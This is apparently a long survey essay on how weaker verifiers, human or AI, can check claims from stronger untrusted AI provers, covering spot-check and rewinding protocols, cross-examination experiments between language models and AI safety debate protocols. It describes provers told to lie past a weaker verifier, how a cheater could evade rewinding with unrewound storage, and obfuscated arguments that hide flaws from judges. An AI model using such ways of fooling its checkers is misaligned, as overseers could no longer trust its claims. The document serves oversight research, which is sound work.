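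The protocol by Chen and colleagues applies the same idea to the list of questions and answers. The prover commits to two polynomials, G for the questions and F for the answers, so that the computation's i-th question is G(i) and its answer is F(i). The verifier picks a random point u, obtains G(u) and F(u) from the prover, and asks the oracle whether F(u) is the right answer to G(u). If F is wrong anywhere, it can agree with the oracle at only a tiny fraction of points. With a million steps and an oracle of degree 1,000, there are at most a billion such points. If u is drawn from 2^128 possible values, the chance of hitting one of them is about 3 in 10^30. The verifier needs only one oracle query, even if the output depends on every answer.

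Chen and colleagues mention the web as a possible oracle, because a standard construction turns any database into a polynomial of this kind. They do not say who would run the oracle. The construction defines the value at a new point as a weighted sum over all the entries, so whoever supplies that value needs the entire database or must have processed it beforehand. Every edit to a page would change the polynomial at almost every point. A human expert could not answer these queries either, because asking for G(u) usually does not correspond to a meaningful question.

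The supplier could be an archive that stores a fixed copy of the web and computes values on request. The verifier would then depend on an institution with vast resources for a calculation the verifier couldn't repeat, based on pages that may be false. The arrangement is more plausible for a well-kept table of drug interactions. A regulator could compute the polynomial from its own table, and the verifier would need to trust only the regulator. Chen and colleagues present the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. Such oracles would better reflect how facts about the world are related.

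### Rewinding the prover

In the spot-check protocol, the fingerprint prevents the prover from adapting its answers to the checks. Guan and colleagues achieve this without cryptography, using a method that works on AI models but not on human witnesses. A verifier that controls the machine running a model can save the model's state, ask a question, then restore the saved state and ask another, so the model has no memory of the first question when it answers the second.

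Suppose a prover has worked through a million oracle calls and holds the answers in memory. The verifier saves the prover's state and asks for answer number 4,017. It restores the state and asks for answer number 88,310. The restored prover has no record of the first question, so its reply can depend only on the saved state and the new question. Its replies to all possible questions therefore form a fixed list, as if it had written them down beforehand.

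Guan and colleagues call this a rewindable interactive proof, and they construct one for any robust computation. The verifier reads the description of the computation once for all future inputs. After that, its running time depends almost entirely on the length of the input and output and on 1/ε. The number of oracle queries is proportional to 1/ε, and the honest prover's work is proportional to the size of the computation. A dishonest prover, even one with unlimited computing power, succeeds with probability at most 1/3.

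One run has an error of 1/3, and repetition reduces it quickly. With 5 per cent robustness, one run checks 36 oracle answers. Twenty runs, each starting with the prover in its initial state, check 720 answers and reduce the error to 1 in 3^20, or about 1 in 3.5 billion.

The guarantee covers fewer provers than ordinary soundness does. It holds only if the verifier can rewind the prover, and Guan and colleagues stress that it fails if a cheating prover has storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. An agent that can write to a file or send a message to another system could keep a record of what the verifier has already asked. The saved state must also include any random numbers the model uses. A customer who reaches a model through a company's website can't verify any of this.

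### A test with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The oracle was a small classifier that predicts the digit from only six of an image's pixels. It was right on 59.4 per cent of random six-pixel views. The computation ran the classifier on many random views of one image and reported whether more than half of the predictions matched a proposed digit.

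The number of views ranged from 2^8, or 256, to 2^26, or about 67 million. At an error of 2^−40, roughly one in a trillion, the verifier needed a median of about 76 oracle queries, and the median stayed between 74 and 80 at every size. For the largest computations, that was 840,000 times fewer queries than a direct evaluation makes. The number of queries hardly changed because median robustness stayed between 0.30 and 0.32, which means a dishonest prover would have had to falsify almost a third of the answers.

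The savings in time were smaller. At 256 views, the verifier took about 7,000 times as long as running the computation directly. It became faster only at about seven million views, and at 67 million it took 12% as long. The prover took about 60 times as long as the direct computation at the larger sizes. These figures understate the advantage when the oracle is slow, because the experiment used precomputed guesses from the classifier, so every query was a quick table lookup. They also leave out the time needed to save and restore a large model, which the protocol treats as zero.

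Guan and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and acknowledge its limits. They used the first 50 images for which the smallest computation accepted the correct digit and was at least 12.5 per cent robust, so the results don't show that most images qualify. More importantly, the verifier didn't need a prover for this task. It could have drawn about as many random views as it checked in the protocol, queried the classifier itself and taken the majority. A prover becomes useful when the computation processes the answers further or uses earlier answers to choose later questions, and the test computations did neither.

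The same objection applies to the claim that drug A raises the level of drug B in most patients. A verifier with access to a random sample of records can check this by counting. The spot-check theorems matter more for a many-step diagnosis in which each test result determines the next test.

### Samples in place of knowledge

A verifier can check a claim by counting cases, without understanding the subject. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2021) studies how much a verifier can check this way. Its framework, PAC verification, is named after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of learning from examples. The prover proposes a hypothesis, such as a rule that predicts which drug combinations are dangerous. The verifier has labelled examples (cases with the right answer attached) from the same unknown source as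 the cases to which the rule will apply. It must accept good hypotheses and reject bad ones, whatever the prover does.

*Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) illustrates the problem with a seller who offers a buyer a model, supposedly trained well on a lot of good data. Suppose the model is right 80 per cent of the time. The buyer can confirm this without expertise or a prover, since 1,000 random labelled cases are enough to measure the accuracy to within about 2.5 percentage points. It is harder to tell whether 80 per cent is good. If the cases are inherently unpredictable, there may be no better model, but if a simple rule would reach 95 per cent, the seller has done a poor job. To find out alone, the buyer might have to search for a better rule, which amounts to learning the task from scratch.

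With an untrusted prover's help, a verifier can sometimes use much less data. Goldwasser and colleagues find a class of hypotheses that takes less data to verify than to learn. For a second class, the prover may choose cases and ask for their labels, while the verifier sees only random cases and can still assess the result. In the drug example, the prover would run experiments with doses of its choice, and the verifier would have only a random set of patient records. This second class contains the Fourier-sparse functions, which combine a few simple patterns.

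However, verification does not always need fewer samples than learning. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a class of functions for which it takes as many, up to a logarithmic factor. A verifier for such a task needs about as much contact with the world as a learner does. *Refereed Learning* (2025) addresses the related problem of assessing opaque models with the help of two competing provers.

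### Where the knowledge goes

These results weaken the first premise of the regress, that checking claims about the world takes broad knowledge of the world. In the spot-check protocols, the verifier can know nothing about medicine or law, as long as it can run the protocol and consult an oracle a few dozen times. But the oracle still needs broad knowledge, because the verifier picks the questions at random after the prover has fixed its answers, and any of the million questions could come up.

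The theorems also define the oracle's answers as correct. In the digit experiment, the classifier's guess counted as the correct answer to each query, even though the classifier was wrong about four times in ten. If most of its guesses for an image had pointed to the wrong digit, accepting that digit would have been correct under the protocol.

This can even put a truthful prover at a disadvantage. Suppose the oracle is an expert who answers 3 per cent of the questions wrongly, and the prover always reports the truth. The prover passes 60 random checks only if none of them falls on one of the expert's mistakes, which has a probability of 0.97^60, or about 16 per cent. A prover that predicts the expert's mistakes and repeats them always passes. A proof about the protocol cannot establish that the person or database behind the oracle should be trusted to decide the answers, because that is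 also a world claim.

The protocols also assume that someone can describe the computation that leads from the oracle's answers to the verdict. Chen and colleagues list the case where nobody can do this as an open problem, since people may want to train AI systems for tasks they don't know how to do themselves. This case is common for claims about the world. For example, an experienced doctor may recognise a drug reaction without being able to list the questions whose answers would establish it, so a verifier would have no list to spot-check.

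A claim that depends on one fact is easy to check if the verifier knows which fact it is and can look it up. If a treatment is safe unless the patient took drug A this morning, the verifier can order a blood test and doesn't need a proof system. Checking is harder when the claim depends on one fact among many, and the prover knows which one but has a reason not to point it out.

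## Can a less informed verifier catch falsehoods by questioning one prover?

A verifier that doesn't know which fact a claim depends on can still question the prover, as lawyers question expert witnesses. This requires only one prover, whereas debate adds an opposing AI to do the questioning. The method works when a false claim forces the prover to give an answer that the verifier can recognise as wrong.

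### What questions can expose

A contradiction takes the least knowledge to spot. Suppose a prover claims that drug A raises the level of drug B. Under questioning, it says that the liver breaks down all of B, but later it says that B leaves the body unchanged in the urine. The verifier needs no pharmacology to see that at least one of these statements is false. But the verifier can't tell which one, and the original claim may still be true.

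Questions can also expose a step that doesn't follow. For example, a prover might argue that A lowers the level of B by blocking the enzyme that breaks B down, when blocking that enzyme would raise it. Identifying such an error is harder than sensing that something is wrong. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave language models long solutions in which experts had identified the errors. GPT-4o distinguished flawed from correct answers to hard science questions about as well as Claude Opus 4, but was worse at finding the actual mistake.

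Errors were especially hard to find in arguments that reached the right conclusion. Among the flawed arguments about whether a computer program worked, the best model identified the error in 77 per cent, but in only 40 per cent of those that reached the right verdict for a wrong reason. Human programmers found the error in 60 and 26 per cent, respectively. They often disagreed about what the error was, so some of the shortfall may come from ambiguity in the task.

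Finally, the prover may say something the verifier can check for itself, for example that a certain journal published a trial of the two drugs in 2019. If the journal published no such trial, the claim loses that support. If it did, the verifier has confirmed the citation, but as Zhang and colleagues point out, the source could still be wrong.

### When repetition helps

If a false claim passes each check with probability r, and the checks are independent, it passes n of them with probability r^n.

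| False-pass rate of one check | After five independent checks | After twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 12% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

If the rate is 1, the verifier learns nothing about whether the claim is true, however many questions it asks, because a false claim would also pass every check.

A verifier's average false-pass rate can hide gaps in its knowledge. Suppose a verifier knows everything about liver enzymes and nothing about kidneys, and half of all false drug claims are about kidneys and the other half about liver enzymes. It catches every falsehood about enzymes and none about kidneys, so its false-pass rate on a single check is 0.5. After five checks the rate is still 0.5, because the same claims pass every time. If the prover can choose what to lie about, it will choose kidneys, and the rate rises to 1.

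The same caution applies to the 36 per cent of false answers that GPT 5.4 accepted in the tests by Davidson and colleagues. Asking the same model five times about a basketball score it has never seen does not give five independent checks, so we can't assume that the share of false answers passing all five would fall to the 0.6 per cent expected from independent checks.

### A guarantee against every prover

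Zhang and colleagues set out conditions under which a person can safely rely on repeated checks. Their model uses three numbers for each round:

- q is an upper limit on the probability that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly.
- c is a lower limit on the probability that the person does carry it out correctly.
- a is a lower limit on the probability that an honest prover gives an adequate answer.

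The limit q must hold for every strategy the prover might use and after every possible conversation so far. In the worst case, a check that the person bungles always passes, so the false-pass rate of the check in practice is at most

r = 1 − c(1 − q).

The verifier keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/r, and a failed check ends the review with a rejection. The verifier accepts once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest allowed probability of accepting a false claim. For δ = 0.05, the threshold is 20. If r is 0.5, the score goes 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, and the verifier accepts after the fifth pass. If the person makes a mistake in one check out of ten, r rises to 0.55 and acceptance takes six passes. Questions that only ask for clarification leave the score unchanged.

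The first theorem shows that the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever the prover does. The proof treats the score as a gambler's stake. When the claim is false, each round multiplies the stake by 1/r with probability at most r and otherwise reduces it to zero, so the stake does not grow on average. A stake that starts at 1 therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20. The rounds don't have to be independent, because the probability that the stake grows in a round is at most r whatever was said in earlier rounds.

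Under the second theorem, an honest prover gets a true claim accepted with a probability of at least (a × c)ⁿ, where n is the number of rounds needed. If a and c are both 0.98 and q is 0.5, five rounds are enough, and the guarantee is about 82 per cent. More rounds protect better against false claims, but ten would lower the guarantee for true ones to 67 per cent, because each extra round gives the prover or the person another chance to make a mistake.

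### Twenty questions about a schedule

These conditions are demanding even with complete records. In the conference schedule example, Zhang and colleagues take a schedule of ten sessions with 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has to be in two places at once. If one requirement fails, a random check has only a 1 in 100 chance of finding it. If the organiser carries out nine checks in ten correctly and δ is 0.05, the score reaches the threshold after 332 passed checks, but the organiser has time for only 20.

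Following up suspicious entries doesn't reduce the number of rounds needed for the guarantee. If the organiser pursues hunches in four rounds out of five and checks a random requirement in the fifth, that number rises from 332 to 1,663. Hunches may well find conflicts faster, but nobody has shown how often they would do so against a prover that steers the conversation, so the guarantee can't count them. Mistakes also weaken the guarantee for conflict-free schedules. If the organiser makes one in every ten checks, the guaranteed probability of accepting such a schedule after 332 rounds is below one in a trillion. Going through all 100 requirements once would be simpler.

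Some calculations can easily be checked within the budget. To check a claimed product of two matrices (tables of numbers), a verifier can multiply it by a random list of 0s and 1s, then compare the result with that of multiplying the same list by the second matrix and then the first. If the claimed product is wrong, the results differ at least half the time. In an example with assumed rates of human error, five such checks met Zhang and colleagues' targets of accepting at most 5 per cent of false claims and at least 90 per cent of true ones. Four checks could not guarantee the first target, and six could not guarantee the second.

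In both examples, the limit q comes from the structure of the task. The claim that drug A raises the level of drug B has no such structure, because nobody can list every way it could be false and draw from that list at random.

A language model acting as the checker rarely provides a usable limit either, because its measured error rate is only an average. For the verifier that knows nothing about kidneys, the only limit that holds for every prover is 1, so a passed check leaves the score unchanged. People face a similar problem, because a prover can present accurate answers in a way that makes mistakes more likely.

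### Questioning between language models

Even without a guarantee, questioning might separate good answers from bad ones in practice. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) tested this with pairs of language models, usually a strong prover and a weaker verifier, using a procedure they call prover-verifier deliberation. Its basic form works as follows.

1. The prover picks an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five separate statements and a short explanation.
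2. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the statement it finds most doubtful.
3. After a challenge, the prover defends that statement and may change its answer.
4. The exchange continues until the verifier accepts or rejects. If it has done neither after twelve turns, the answer counts as rejected.

The procedure treats an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover has never changed it. The verifier doesn't see the answer key and has no search tool.

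In one published dialogue, the question was how to design a test kit for a retrovirus, whose genes consist of RNA. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the prover, chose to convert the RNA to DNA before sequencing it. Claude Haiku 4.5, the verifier, objected that modern machines can sequence RNA directly. Sonnet replied that conversion was the standard, validated method under current regulatory norms, and Haiku accepted this. Sonnet's answer was correct, but Haiku could object only because it knew about direct sequencing, and it took the claim about regulation on trust.

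Sedoc and colleagues used two sets of questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The other has 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. The gap in the table is the accuracy of the accepted, unchanged answers minus the accuracy of all the others, in percentage points.

| Questions | Prover / verifier | Accepted unchanged | Accuracy of these | Accuracy of the rest | Gap |
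|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 93.5% | 51.1% | +42.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% | +34.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% | +6.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% | −7.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Opus 4.6 / Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% | +4.3 |
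| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% | +27.9 |

Sedoc and colleagues give two sets of figures for Sonnet and Haiku on GPQA Diamond, and both show a large gap. The table uses the set from their appendix, as do Zhang and colleagues. In the main results, Haiku accepted 77 per cent of the answers, of which 84.2 per cent were right, for a gap of 32.0 points.

On GPQA Diamond, questioning clearly helped the verifier pick out correct answers in two of the three pairs. Haiku accepted 101 of Sonnet's 151 correct initial answers unchanged, but only 7 of its 47 wrong ones. GPT-5.4-mini accepted 83 of 153 correct answers and 2 of 45 wrong ones. For the Gemini pair, the gap between correct and wrong answers was small, and its 95 per cent confidence interval just included zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro made so few mistakes that most of the answers Flash-Lite rejected were correct.

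Sedoc and colleagues also paired Gemini 3.1 Pro with a stronger verifier, GPT-5.5-pro, and the gap grew to 17.3 points. They attribute the increase to the stronger verifier's persistence, since it asked for 14.3 rounds on average, compared with 1.9 for the weaker verifier. But that run also allowed up to six attempts at each question, which may explain part of the increase.

### Fifteen chemistry questions

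The most impressive result is in chemistry, where every GPT-5.4 answer that GPT-5.4-mini accepted unchanged was correct. Sedoc and colleagues take this as a sign that a small model can catch errors in a chain of reasoning without knowing the answer, for example by asking how one step follows from the one before.

But the verifier accepted only about 15 of the 93 chemistry answers (16 per cent). If 18 per cent of the answers a verifier accepted were wrong on average, 15 accepted answers would still all be correct in about one trial out of 20. The chemistry verifier also failed to accept about 42 correct answers among the other 78.

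The small model was probably selecting for correct answers, since 15 of these answers picked at random would almost never all be correct. It may have done this by following the reasoning, or it may have accepted only the answers that it could have given itself. The accuracy figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Provers told to lie

In these runs the prover defended its own best answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran two further tests on GPQA Diamond, in which they gave Sonnet the correct answer and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku was again the verifier and wasn't told about this instruction. In one test, Sonnet picked a plausible wrong option and argued for it, and Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 answers (6.1 per cent). In the other, the researchers also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence. Haiku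 accepted 18 answers (9.1 per cent), but the difference between the two tests could easily be due to chance.

Haiku therefore rejected more than nine in ten of the lies. It had accepted two thirds of Sonnet's correct answers in the ordinary runs, so it wasn't just rejecting everything. Four of the rejections across both tests occurred because Sonnet's output was in the wrong format, which the procedure counted as a failure, and not because of the questioning.

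Haiku failed to catch 7 of Sonnet's 47 honest mistakes (15 per cent), a higher rate than for Sonnet's lies. The numbers are small, and the two sets of questions probably differ in difficulty. The lies covered all 198 questions, including those where Haiku could easily see the right answer, while the honest mistakes fell on questions that were hard for Sonnet and probably for Haiku too. Still, a verifier that does well against lies may do worse against honest mistakes.

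Zhang and colleagues do not treat 6.1 or 9.1 per cent as an estimate of q. The tests covered only one prover, given two sets of instructions, and a model trained to get wrong answers past Haiku might succeed far more often.

### Accepting what it cannot evaluate

On Humanity's Last Exam, the answers that Haiku accepted from Sonnet were less accurate than the ones it didn't accept. Haiku accepted 32 per cent of the wrong initial answers unchanged and 25 per cent of the correct ones. A user who kept only the accepted answers would have been right 15 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a user who kept every answer.

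Sedoc and colleagues attribute this inversion to gaps in Haiku's knowledge. To challenge a statement, a verifier needs to know enough about the subject to find something doubtful in it. Haiku therefore challenges answers on subjects it partly understands and accepts answers on those it doesn't understand at all. Questions on the subjects it doesn't understand are also the hardest, and Sonnet is most often wrong on them.

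An invented example shows how this can produce the observed gap. Suppose there are 200 questions. On 100 of them the verifier knows a little, and the prover gets 30 right. The verifier challenges most of these answers and accepts 20, of which 6 are right. On the other 100 the verifier knows nothing, and the prover gets only 10 right. The verifier sees little to object to and accepts 50, of which 5 are right. In total it accepts 70 answers, of which 11 (16 per cent) are right. Of the 130 it doesn't accept, 29 (22 per cent) are right. The verifier does no worse than chance within each group, but the answers it accepts are right less often overall because it is more lenient where the prover is less reliable.

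The explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody recorded which questions Haiku understood. The inversion itself is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues re-analysed the runs and found a 95 per cent interval of −13.9 to +0.1 for the gap of −7.1 points, which includes zero. They could not recompute the gap of +4.3 points for Opus and Sonnet, because the records for that pair don't show whether the prover changed its answer. Only the GPT-5.5 and Gemini pair has a clear gap, and even that pair showed an inversion of 24.3 points on engineering questions, although there were only 25 of them.

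A weaker conclusion is safer. Haiku's verdicts were useful on GPQA Diamond but not on Humanity's Last Exam. The prover, the verifier and the basic procedure were the same, but how much the two models knew about the questions differed between the benchmarks.

### Who can see the gap?

A user needs to know the right answers to tell from the gap whether a verifier has reached the limit of its competence, because the gap is a difference between two accuracies. Sedoc and colleagues claim instead that the procedure itself provides this warning, and they call the collapse of the gap a "ground-truth-free signal". Zhang and colleagues, who include the same three researchers, later state that computing the gap takes correctness labels.

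Without the answer key, a user can see how many answers the verifier accepts and how long its questioning lasts. The share of accepted answers is a poor guide to how well the verifier selects. Across the six pairings in the table, the gap was −7.1 points when the verifier accepted 31 per cent of answers, +34.8 at 43 per cent, +27.9 at 52, +42.4 at 55, +6.6 at 57 and +4.3 at 67. The lowest share and the two highest went with poor selection, but six pairings on two tests don't establish a rule, and a low share could just as well come from a competent verifier facing a poor prover.

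A developer could measure the gap on old questions with known answers, but would then be relying on a track record to hold for new ones. The move from GPQA Diamond to Humanity's Last Exam shows how badly a track record can transfer.

### Consistent falsehoods

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) had one language model cross-examine another about simple facts, using models far weaker than today's. An "examiner" questioned an "examinee" about a claim the examinee had made, asked follow-up questions and then decided whether the claim was correct. For example, one examinee said that the Greek god of marriage was Hera. When the examiner asked who the god of marriage was, the examinee answered Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the claim.

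The examiner and the examinee were often the same model with different instructions, so the examiner had no extra knowledge. With ChatGPT in both roles and a majority vote over three examinations, questioning still caught 76 to 84 per cent of false claims, depending on the set of questions. Asking the model whether it was sure caught 18 to 36 per cent.

Cohen and colleagues then read 96 of the examinations. In about 80 per cent of the cases where the examiner had accepted a false claim, the examinee had also given false answers to the questions. In one, the examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight corners, when it has six. Questioned about this, it repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each corner. Both statements are true of a cube, so the examiner could not find a contradiction between them.

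Such errors do not seem to become less common as models get larger. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question up to sixteen times and separated the errors that varied from those that had the same meaning every time. In the Qwen and Llama families, the varying errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of constant ones stayed about the same or rose slightly. A detector that looks for disagreement between answers did well on varying errors but performed roughly at chance on constant ones. The latter result is true almost by definition, since constant errors produce no disagreement to detect.

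Cross-examination is a stronger test than repeating a question because it can catch some errors that a prover repeats every time. Sonnet gave the same answer all eight times to 142 questions from GPQA Diamond, and 12 of those answers were wrong. When Sedoc and colleagues had Haiku question Sonnet in separate runs, either Haiku did not accept the answer or Sonnet changed it on 8 of those 12 questions. The same happened on 27 of the 130 questions that Sonnet had answered correctly. Haiku could help because it knew some things itself and could follow parts of the reasoning.

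Neither follow-up questions nor rewinding the prover is enough when the prover's account is consistent and the verifier knows nothing that conflicts with it. Suppose a prover has learned from a mistaken reference work that the liver breaks down drug B and that drug A blocks the enzyme responsible. Asked about dosage, timing or patients with liver disease, it gives answers that follow from those two statements. Rewinding it between questions doesn't help, because it isn't changing its story to suit each question. A verifier that knew B leaves the body through the kidneys could expose the error with its first question.

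## Can two opposed provers make up for what the judge does not know?

A verifier that doesn't know that drug B leaves the body through the kidneys has no reason to ask about them. A second expert who knows this and has something to gain by raising it could ask instead. Debate is meant to create this situation by having two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, who acts as the verifier.

### An opponent who knows where to look

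*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. Two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where this holds.

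In their example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends one in Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it is warmer, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge now has to settle only how long the service takes, which the passport office can confirm, rather than compare the two places in every respect.

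An opponent can save the judge a lot of work. Suppose Alice claims that exactly 41,300 of about a million patients who took drugs A and B had a bleed. With only Alice, the judge would have to open nearly every record to check this, as with the claim that no patient had a bleed. If Bob has also read the records, the judge can check the claim another way.

1. Alice says how many of the bleeds are in each half of the records. The two numbers must add up to 41,300.
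2. If her total is false, at least one of these numbers is false as well. Bob says which one.
3. Alice divides that half in two and gives a number for each part, and Bob again picks one.
4. After 20 rounds only one record remains. The judge opens it and sees whether Alice described it correctly.

Irving and colleagues describe this procedure for counting prime numbers. The judge does 20 additions and looks up one record. If Alice's count is right, she can give true numbers in every round, and Bob cannot win. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, for any problem an efficient debate can decide, the part of the transcript the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

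Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels of each image and was 59.4 per cent accurate when those pixels were chosen at random. Guan and colleagues later used a similar classifier, with the same accuracy, as an oracle. In the debates, two programs took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them. The correct digit won 88.9 per cent of the time when the lying program had to name its digit in advance, and 74.4 per cent when it could change its digit during the game.

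### Which protein model is better?

*Refereed Learning* gives the clearest account of what a judge can gain from two opposed provers. In its main example, a researcher wants to know which of two AI models better predicts how proteins interact. Testing a single prediction is expensive because a laboratory has to make the proteins, purify them and image them with an electron microscope. Two provers offer to help. One is honest, but the researcher doesn't know which.

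1. The researcher draws a random sample of protein pairs and sends it to both provers.
2. For every pair, each prover reports what the two models predict and what the experiment shows.
3. If the reports differ, the researcher picks one value on which they differ and checks it.
4. The check exposes one of the provers. The researcher relies on the other prover's reports for the whole sample and chooses the model with fewer errors.

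A researcher working alone would need on the order of 10,000 experiments to compare the models' error rates to within one percentage point. With one untrusted prover, the protocol by Goldwasser and colleagues still requires about 100 results that the prover hasn't seen. With two provers, the researcher runs at most one experiment, although the provers must run thousands.

A random sample is of little use if both models are nearly perfect, for example if one is wrong about one pair in a billion and the other about two. *Refereed Learning* handles this case by having the provers lead the researcher to the pairs on which the models disagree. The halving procedure proves that these pairs are a fair sample of all the disagreements. If a model's loss is the share of its predictions that are wrong, the protocol guarantees

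Pr[loss of the chosen model ≤ (1 + ε) × loss of the better model] ≥ 1 − β,

where ε and β can be as small as the researcher likes, at the price of more communication. One experiment is still enough. With a single prover, a comparable result would take an experiment on almost every possible pair. If some mistakes count as worse than others, the factor rises from 1 + ε to 3 + ε.

The researcher must be free to choose which experiment to run. If the researcher gets only random pairs with their results, a precision of one percentage point takes at least about 100 pairs, even with two provers. A dishonest prover can behave as if its favoured model were perfect, and nothing contradicts it until a pair turns up on which the two models differ. The same limit applies if the researcher can choose experiments but can learn how common each pair is only from samples.

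The provers may also have more work than they can do, because finding every input on which two opaque models disagree may require trying every possible input. A 60-bit input has about 10^18 possible values. Reading the models' code doesn't generally avoid this search, because a fast method would also solve problems that computer scientists believe take exponential time. The work is manageable for models that depend on only a few known features of the input.

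All these guarantees assume that one prover is honest and well informed, and that the researcher can query the ground truth. "Honest" here also means free of mistakes. Suppose an honest laboratory misreads 5 results and a dishonest one falsifies 20 others, which is enough to decide a close contest. If the researcher checks one of the 25 disputed values at random, there is a 20 per cent chance that it is one the honest laboratory misread, and the researcher would then believe the dishonest one about everything else.

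*Refereed Learning* suggests that the assumption of honesty may be stronger than necessary, since such protocols often seem to work when both provers are selfish but want opposite outcomes. Competing provers already use a related protocol commercially to check computations, but there anyone can repeat the disputed step.

### When neither side can find the flaw

Bob had counted the patient records himself, so he could say which half Alice had miscounted. He may also know that a claim is false without knowing where the argument for it goes wrong.

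Suppose Alice claims that a number with several hundred digits is prime. Bob learns from a quick test that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the number's factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains an actual factor. At least one of the ten claims is false, but Bob can only guess which. If he guesses wrong, the judge finds no error and Alice wins. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, note that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments, so a debater may not need to plan one.

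Alice can also escape by shifting her meaning. She might use "the level of drug B" for the peak concentration in one round and the daily average in another, whichever suits her. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano added cross-examination to debate to prevent this. Bob can question a copy of Alice from an earlier point in the debate. Like a rewound prover, the copy doesn't know what was argued later, so it can't adjust its definition to fit. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues write in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) that debate with cross-examination can in theory settle even questions whose proofs are exponentially long. That result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could easily find the factors of Alice's number, and cross-examination doesn't help Bob if he can't find them.

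One remedy is to make Alice write out her full argument in steps that a person could judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) showed that an honest debater can then win with a feasible amount of computation, even if the opponent uses exponentially more. But Alice can no longer skip the parts of the argument that nobody disputes, which was much of what made debate attractive.

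Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps the short arguments but changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, says how probable it is that each part is true, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then has to pick one of Bob's probabilities and show whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that part, and a person judges the last part. Alice's reward depends on the size of the error she exposes.

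In the example with the ten ranges, Bob can rate each of Alice's claims as 90 per cent likely to be true, yet say that at least one is almost certainly false. If Alice can't tell which claim is false either, she will usually pick a true one, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only 0.1. If she repeats the trick inside that claim, he is off by about 0.01. She therefore gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw.

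### Arguments that can survive a few mistakes

But Bob can also defeat a true claim under this protocol by casting slight doubt on many of its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest Alice to find a stable argument. In a stable argument, if each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is a small number.

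The paper's example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds do, a quarter of those would have to be flawed to erase the majority, so ρ is 4. For a chain of ten steps that all have to be right, ρ is 10. The reward guaranteed to an honest Alice shrinks as ρ grows. In a debate with three levels below the original claim, the guarantee is 1/256 of the scale when ρ is 4 but only 1/10,000 when it is 10. A signal that small could be hard to train on in practice.

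An honest Alice must also be able to answer every part of her own argument correctly. Bob's protection against lies holds on average over many questions, not for each one, and the computation he needs grows exponentially with the number of parts, reaching a factor of about a billion for ten parts. The protocol rejects true claims that have no stable argument, so it gives up completeness but keeps soundness. The current version of the paper, from July 2026, corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

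*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improves on these guarantees with a simpler protocol. After Alice divides her claim into parts, Bob either picks a part to debate further or shows that too few mistakes would be enough to overturn her argument, in which case she loses. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the published papers on a question support her, when fewer than half do. If Bob picks at random from the papers she counts, he has at least a one in four chance of finding one that doesn't support her. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single wrongly counted paper could decide the matter, and Bob might have to check all 50. The rules don't allow her to rest a claim on such a narrow majority.

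If each of these papers rests on 99 others, and each of those on 99 more, there are 970,299 items at the bottom. With a one in four chance at each of the three levels, Bob reaches a false item in at least one run out of 64 on average. About 190 runs, each ending in one human judgment, give a 95 per cent chance of catching the lie. The guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

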